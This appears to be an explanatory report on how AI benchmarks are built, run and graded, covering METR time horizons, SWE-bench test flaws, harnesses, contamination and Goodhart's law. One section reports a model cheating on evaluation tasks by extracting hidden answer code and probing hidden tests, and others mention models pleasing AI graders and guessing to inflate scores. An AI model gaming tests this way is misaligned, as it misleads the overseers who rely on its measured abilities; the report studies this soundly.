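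If AI scored almost perfectly on any of the three benchmarks, Brand and Burnham would expect office work to change as programming already has, with more delegating and checking, but they wouldn't expect AI to replace whole jobs. They also say that the names GDPval and Remote Labor Index are too broad, since GDP and remote labour include far more than either benchmark covers. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of the categories of work activity in the economy, more than any other benchmark in the comparison.

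Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time checking takes. Let *H* be the time an expert needs to do a task, *R* the time to review a model's attempt, *M* the time the model takes, and *w* the chance that its work beats the expert's. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result falls short, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. That makes *T* about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and using it this way would have slowed the experts down. Even with a model that won every time, the review would still take 109 minutes, so the whole job would take a little over a quarter as long as before.

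The calculation understates how useful the model is in one respect, because an expert can often repair a draft instead of starting again. However, it also leaves out the harm that dangerous mistakes can do. When experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they put about 3% of the failures in the worst category, which includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

Adamczewski said on the podcast that GDPval's designers had presented it as a leading indicator of automation but that, going by productivity statistics, it hadn't worked as one. Burnham replied that nobody should have expected such self-contained tasks to predict automation. Patwardhan and colleagues write in their paper that earlier technologies took years or decades to spread through the economy. If AI takes as long, GDPval could still be a leading indicator even when productivity doesn't change in the first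 few months after a high score. But its designers would have to say how long the lag should be for that claim to be refutable.

### MirrorCode and exact instructions

Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, keeps the precise instructions but drops the limit on length. The system can run the original program on any input, so it can answer for itself any question the documentation leaves open.

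The designers can make the tasks harder by choosing larger programs. The smallest are utilities such as the command that lists the files in a folder. The largest that Adamczewski had prepared ran to roughly 100,000 lines of code, and in principle the method could extend to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. A designer who underestimates AI progress can therefore move to a bigger program without inventing a new kind of test.

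Epoch AI reported early results in 2026. The hardest task that AI systems had definitely completed was rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks, but he called the guess extremely speculative and had no measurements of human times. The systems made substantial progress on the largest programs but didn't finish them, even after producing up to about a billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). His best guess was that they would finish those too if they could keep working for longer.

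The programs are public, so their source code may have been in a system's training data. However, Epoch AI found that systems do nearly as well when they have to write in programming languages that have little training material. The systems can't simply be copying memorised code, though they may still have memorised how a program was organised.

These results suggest that length alone doesn't necessarily make a task too hard for an AI system. In the same period, an Epoch AI writer asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack, part of a publishing routine that takes him about two hours. One agent resorted to scrolling down the page and reading the text from screenshots. Another moved the main text but made up the footnotes. So a system could complete what may be weeks of programming but fail at a few hours of clerical work. One difference is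 that a system working on MirrorCode can check its progress at any time by comparing its program's output with the original's. The agent that made up the footnotes had no comparable check.

Customers can rarely give a programmer a working copy of the program they want, because a customer who already has the program usually doesn't need a new one. Some projects do resemble MirrorCode, such as moving an old program to a new language. Adamczewski wants to know how much of AI research has similarly clear goals, since that would help show how far results like MirrorCode's apply to AI research.

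### Twenty steps in a row

A longer task gives a system more opportunities to go wrong. As in the earlier ten-step example, the chance of finishing is the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A system that is 95% reliable per step finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable finishes it 82% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, the two systems would score almost the same. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to repeated jobs. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time will get three bookings in a row right only 34.3% of the time.

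This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, mistakes often occur together. Suppose a system misunderstands one job in twenty, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It is still 95% reliable per step, but it finishes 95% of its jobs. If the same number of mistakes were instead spread evenly, with exactly one in each job, the system would never finish a job. An average reliability of 95% per step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 95%.

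Systems can also catch their mistakes. Suppose a system notices a share *c* of its failed steps and tries each of those once more, with the same chance of success as before. Its reliability per step rises to

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,c\,p$$

| Share of failed steps the system notices | Finishes 20 steps, at 95% per step | Finishes 20 steps, at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
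| 80% | 79% | 96% |
| All | 95% | 99.8% |

A system that is 95% reliable per step and detects 80% of its failures does almost as well as one that is 99% reliable and detects none. This may be why systems get so far in MirrorCode, where many mistakes show up as a difference between two outputs. An analyst who has misunderstood what the manager wants has no similar way to find the mistake until somebody reads the report.

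Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's results on GDPval somewhat by telling it to check its work, including by converting its files to images and looking at them. The share of runs in which it inspected its files this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Errors may remain after inspection because the system doesn't notice them or fails to fix them.

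### A lower level or slower growth?

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the messiness of real work doesn't imply that its automation is a long way off. He is sure that models perform considerably worse on real-world work than on benchmarks because of this messiness (a "messiness tax"), but he isn't convinced that it slows their improvement.

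His argument uses METR's measurements of time horizons, which have grown exponentially. For simplicity Barak assumes that they double every six months. Suppose that messiness multiplies the time horizon by a fixed fraction *c*:

$$H_{\text{messy}}(t) = c \, H_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

Then both horizons double every six months, and the one for messy tasks reaches any given length 6 × log₂(1/*c*) months later. If messiness cuts the horizon to an eighth, the delay is three doublings, or 18 months. The delay would stay the same even as the gap in hours widened.

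Barak points to a similar pattern across success rates. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 26 minutes at 80%, but horizons at both rates have doubled at about the same pace. METR has also studied visual computer use, in which a system has to read a screen and operate ordinary programs. Epoch AI reports that time horizons on these tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grow at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year, which puts computer use about three years behind.

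These comparisons show that AI capability can be much lower on one measure than on another and still grow at the same rate. They don't show that this holds for messy tasks, because requiring greater reliability or the use of a mouse doesn't make a task's instructions any less clear. Unclear aims may be harder to overcome, since developers have difficulty training a system when they can't easily tell whether it has succeeded. Barak calls the question open, and says that field experiments are few and have had mixed results. He does take the rapid rise in AI use as a sign that capabilities carry over from the laboratory, but use could also be rising because people have learned to separate out the well-defined parts of messy jobs and give those to AI.

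Testing a single generation of models can't show whether progress on messy tasks keeps pace with progress on clean ones. In the invented figures below, the horizon on clean tasks doubles every six months. The horizon on messy tasks starts out an eighth as long and then doubles either every six months or only once a year.

| | Clean tasks | Messy tasks, same growth | Messy tasks, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
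| Now | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| In one year | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| In two years | 16 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

The two possibilities look identical at first but differ by a factor of four after two years. To tell them apart, researchers would need clean and messy versions of the same tasks, measurements of how long people take on both, and results from several generations of models under the same conditions. If the ratio of the messy horizon to the clean one stayed roughly constant, Barak would be right about the slope, but if it kept falling, messiness would be slowing progress as well as lowering the starting point.

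GDPval's shortened prompts could begin such a series. OpenAI reported results for only one model, which scored lower on the shortened prompts, but one model's results can't show how scores grow over time. Running the same full and shortened prompts on each new model would allow that comparison. For software, researchers could track how many patches pass automatic checks and how many a project's maintainers would merge.

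The Remote Labor Index can't yet show a trend. The rise from 2.5% to 4% represents three or four more projects, and the developers improved the systems' tools and extended the time limit between the two results. Mazeika and colleagues expected progress to be hard to detect while scores were near zero, so they also have graders compare two AI attempts at the same project and judge which is closer to completing it. These comparisons can show improvement before any client would accept the work, but they can't show how long it will take to reach that point.

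## Running the system and grading its work

After choosing the tasks, designers need a way to grade the results. They can use a program, another AI model or a person.

Programs are the cheapest graders. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each new model six times on every task in its collection, about 1,000 runs in all. A program can grade those runs for almost nothing. An expert who spent an hour on each, as GDPval's graders typically did, would need about half a working year. A program also applies the same standard every time. But it checks only what its author thought to check, so it may accept a patch that fixes a bug but leaves the code unreadable. METR has found that AI agents score substantially lower when graders judge their work as a whole.

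AI judges cost far less than experts and can mark reports and essays that no simple program can check. How well they agree with people depends on the subject. In ImpactBench, experts usually agreed with the automated judge. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had AI models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Models may also learn to please an AI judge. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which might not be what the user wanted, though this is his impression as a user rather than a measurement.

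Human graders can notice faults that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. METR measured this disagreement in a study of software patches.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which systems write patches for 500 problems from 12 public software projects, and a program tests each patch. In March 2026, METR reported the results of showing such patches to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

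Four maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31, which had failed, to check this assumption. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers considered a patch that the tests had rejected valid on only one of them.

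The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written for the same projects. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68%. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, and much of their disagreement with the earlier decisions was over finishing touches.

METR treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided the models' acceptance rates by it:

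$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that maintainers accept its work half as often as human work. The human patches all pass the automatic tests, so the test scores need no such adjustment. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By the usual formula for sampling error, the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the model's adjusted rate between 42% and 62%.

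On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. The table shows how the result changes with the analysis, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number in the last column means that acceptance rates grew more slowly than test scores.

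| Analysis | Gap (points) | Difference in growth (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without dividing by the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches that had passed the tests: some didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. A programmer can usually tidy a working patch faster than repair a broken one, so counting accepted patches understates the improvement.

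METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR says the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

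The evidence that acceptance by maintainers is growing more slowly than test scores is much weaker than the evidence for a gap between the two. The difference in growth is significant only at the 10% level, and it nearly disappears if the analysis includes only models that led the field at release. Slower growth in percentage points also may not mean much. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that pass the tests, then when test scores doubled from 40% to 80%, acceptance would also double, from 20% to 40%, but it would rise by half as many points.

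One critic argued that acceptance rates hadn't improved at all since early 2025. The critic left out each model in turn and predicted its rate from the others. A flat line did better than METR's rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But five models are too few to settle the argument, because a slope fitted to four noisy points can easily miss the fifth even when the improvement is real. Other readers objected that the sample mixed companies' strongest models with cheaper ones, and ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a big step forward.

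### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. Suppose somebody asks for a program to reject negative ages. The original programmer wrote a function called `check_age`, and the tests call that function by name. A system that solves the problem without a function of that name will fail, even though it was never told to write one. Such tests are common because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, the project's programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

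OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to the technology site The Decoder, the audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. Teams of three software developers had already screened every task for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

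These results and METR's check, which found wrongly rejected patches on only one task in 27, can both be right because they measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR examined whether particular rejected patches were any good. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. OpenAI also picked tasks that models often failed, which probably have a higher share of unfair tests.

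After the first audit, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents ran the flagged tasks' tests and inspected the code several times, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

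Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions can make a good system fail, while tests that check too little can let a bad patch pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but the AI agents did so in only 4.1%, so the AI reviewers may be worse at noticing when a test is too easy.

Models can score above two-thirds even though a third of the tasks are broken. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Lenient tests can't easily account for all of these, because they affect only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. On the rest, the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code from training.

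### Prompts, tools and budgets

Even with the same tasks and the same grader, a model's score depends on how the testers run it. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI instructs the model not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function everywhere, including in the tests, and then fail because the grader uses the original tests, which still use the old name.

The model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act. In Epoch AI's harness, the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and then chooses the next action. It can continue until it has used 2 million new tokens or reread 20 million old ones. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history, where the model could look up the human solution. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the computing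 environment and the token limits, then reran the main models. Their scores rose significantly, though the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI made all three changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the rise.

METR (2026) saw mixed effects when it replaced its own testing software, or harness, with one from UK AISI. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o had done better with the old harness. A harness can therefore suit some models more than others. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a much larger difference on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

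Many models now have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard removed nine on which a substitute model stepped in. Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the others to close the gap, so the missing tasks probably didn't decide the order. But the effort setting can change the order. Zvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads another index at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals at "xhigh".

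Testers can measure how results change as spending rises, instead of picking one budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such experiment, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 on labour for each 1% gain in speed, though it calls the figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast entry.

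METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR's estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. A test with a $1,000 budget could therefore favour the best AI model, while one with a $10,000 budget could favour the person.

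### Average and best performance

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. Its average score could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right on four of the five attempts.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how widely the measures can differ. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

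| What counts as success | Approximate result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeding on every run | One third | Can somebody rely on it without checking? |
| Average over all runs | One half | How often does a single attempt work? |
| Succeeding on at least one run | Two thirds | Can somebody get the task done by trying again? |

If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would include at least one success 98% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because GPT-5 never solved some of the tasks. Repeating a run therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests.

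People can also improve the prompt, add tools or help the system when it gets stuck. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the search for a system's best performance. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks and measures performance on a separate set, so that it doesn't tailor the set-up to the test tasks.

Average performance matters most to a firm that wants to know what its staff will get from a system, provided the test uses the firm's own tools and budget. A government that worries about misuse needs to know the best result anyone could get, since an attacker may spend months on the problem and needs only one success. Testing can't fully establish that, because somebody else may find a better prompt or tool. The testers' best result shows that the system can do at least that much. If the system fails a task, it may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have tried hard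 enough. METR's maintainers judged single attempts with a plain set-up, so their verdicts show what the models usually produced under those conditions, not the best the models could have done.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

To calculate time horizons, METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

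METR then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the probability *P* that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k}$$

*H* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *H*. *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's original time horizons, 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, give a *k* of about 0.83. If the curve also held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute or less.

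The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more, because even a perfect system couldn't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. The 80% time horizon is a workable compromise. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, so it also falls in a range where METR has more tasks.

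METR's January 2026 collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

This makes long time horizons hard to estimate. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, to find the boundary between them. When a model solves nearly everything, there is little data to show where its success rate would drop. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. Five long tasks can't narrow such a range much, because a model with a 50% chance of solving each one would still solve at least four or at most one of them 37.5% of the time.

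The results also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it moved from an earlier set of 170 tasks to the set of 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Changes like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and that most of the changes came from the tasks and chance.

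The human times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with Barak's fixed messiness tax, an error of the same proportion in every human time would leave the slope of the trend unchanged. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to its better workers. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

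A task that takes people ten times as long isn't always much harder for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A sudden jump in time horizons may partly mean that models have reached the range where longer tasks aren't much harder.

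METR's task times may also differ from how long the same work takes on the job. Its testers have never seen the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours. Somebody who knows the code might finish much sooner. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI tasks inside their own companies. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

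Naam mentions that experts may be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. Even if experts were always ten times faster, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. Messier tasks could explain it, but so could differences in how the companies timed the work or chose which jobs to give to AI. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, so the exact ratios are less convincing than the general point that real work gave much shorter times.

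### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted early versions of its work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

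METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten runs on long tasks, succeeding without cheating in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR had so few long tasks that differences like these greatly changed the fitted curve.

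Each rule also has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly but found a quicker way, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

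METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so it based its conclusion about risk mostly on other evidence. Other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which made Sol, and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR therefore concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

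METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompt and the exact wording of the task. A clearer ban on looking for hidden tests might have reduced the cheating, which would have changed the measured time horizon without changing Sol's capability.

### The new collection of November 2026

In a February 2026 progress report, METR said that models were close to the limit of its task collection. It published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

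METR had considered its old measurements unreliable at 16 hours, far short of a week, so it needed longer tasks even to make such an estimate. But timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If three people each try a week-long task, METR has to pay for three weeks of work to get one human time, and some of the people may fail. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates.

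The open-ended tasks need human graders again. In one, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems. Its own researchers judged the results and found none of them useful.

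## Training towards the test, and scores that reach the ceiling

Training can raise a model's score in several ways. If a new model beats its predecessor on a benchmark of chemistry questions, its training text may have included the questions and their answers. Its developers may have paid chemists to write thousands of similar questions and trained it on those. Or it may have become better at reasoning, in which case it would also do better in many other subjects. These causes often occur together, but they lead to different predictions about how useful the model will be in a laboratory.

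When test questions leak into training data, researchers call it contamination. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this often happens with prominent benchmarks, either directly or through close paraphrases, which a search for exact copies would miss. Training on similar questions isn't cheating, and it can teach a model real chemistry, as past papers can teach a student. But it's hard to tell from the score how much of the skill carries over to other work.

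### Checks for leaked questions

A test designer can keep some questions secret and see whether models do worse on them. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard, unpublished maths problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the easier part, Tiers 1–3, but solutions to only 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest part, Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups:

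| | Problems with solutions known to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's model had memorised the solutions, it would have scored close to 100% on the first group. A smaller advantage is harder to rule out. The model did better on the known problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse on those in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. One group may also contain harder problems than the other.

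Testers can also use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 flaws in the Chrome browser, all from the previous three months. On this version, Astra scored 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when fewer limits cut its attempts short.

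Astra's 61-point drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new flaws may be harder. OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. The gap between the models is more informative. Astra led by 21.5 points on the old flaws and by at least 27.5 on the new ones, so it is probably better at this work, not just trained on more text about the old flaws.

### Goodhart's law

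Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A simple model shows how this can happen to a benchmark. Let a system's score be the sum of its general ability and a skill that helps only on this test:

$$S = G + T$$

One source of *T* is knowing how the test awards marks. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises their scores, but an answer of "I don't know" would be more useful to a doctor.

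In the table below, a hidden second test covers the same subject and is equally difficult, but system B's developers could not prepare for it. The test-specific skill therefore adds nothing to system B's score on that test.

| | General ability | Test-specific skill | Score | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| System B | 52 | 28 | 80 | 52 |

System B leads by 20 points on the public test, but only 2 of those points come from general ability. The hidden test shows this if it is long enough. With 100 questions, two equally good systems would differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time. A test of that length could probably be used to distinguish a 2-point lead from a 20-point lead, but it couldn't be used to distinguish a 2-point lead from no lead.

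Real tests also tend to share formats and topics, so some test-specific skill carries over. If a fraction *r* of it does, system B leads on the second test by

$$2 + 18r$$

If half carries over, the lead is 11 points. But a researcher would see the same lead if system B's general ability had risen by 11 points and nothing else had carried over. The researcher can't tell these explanations apart with one extra test. Several hidden tests that have little in common would help, because a skill that raises the scores on all of them is more likely to be general.

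Goodhart's law can apply even if nobody trains a model for the test. Developers often make several versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. If general ability and test-specific skill vary independently among the versions, and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from general ability is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

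where Var is the variance, a measure of how much the versions differ. If they differ equally in both respects, half of the winner's lead is test-specific on average. A secret test loses some of its value in the same way once developers use its results to choose between versions.

### If a program can grade it, a company can train on it

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to good grades more likely. This requires tasks and an automatic grader, and so does a benchmark. Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating AI systems, is also a training platform.

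Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents training towards the test, because a company that knows what kind of task to expect can write similar ones and train on them. Benchmarks may therefore favour the tasks that are easiest to train on, and overstate how well AI does work that is harder to grade.

Maths has the clearest right and wrong answers of any subject, and AI has improved at it very quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI system scored 55% on a test of school maths problems, slightly below the 60% scored by children aged nine to twelve. By 2023, that test was easy for OpenAI's best model, which also scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test.

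This argument shows that companies can train models for a benchmark, but not that the resulting skill is useless elsewhere. Epoch AI has two pieces of evidence that skills transfer. The first is that models have improved at chess-like puzzles from a game Epoch AI hasn't named, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. The second is the earlier MirrorCode result that models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones.

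Both results are evidence that models can do more than they have practised. But software can check both the puzzles and the programs, so the results show transfer from one well-defined task to another. Epoch AI is less sure how well skills carry over to tasks that are hard to grade.

Outsiders also don't know what companies train on. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham pointed out that a company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble a secret benchmark. He suggested keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, such as one on routine office work and one on video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together.

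### GPQA's two years

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Burnham dates GPQA's useful life from its creation in late 2023 to the winter of 2025. During that period, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. o1 immediately saturated some supposedly hard maths benchmarks, but it raised GPQA scores sharply without saturating the test. Burnham attributes GPQA's survival to the effort that went into making it, since several experts reviewed each question.

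The table shows OpenAI's figures from September 2026. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 GPQA questions, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done at a computer's command line.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
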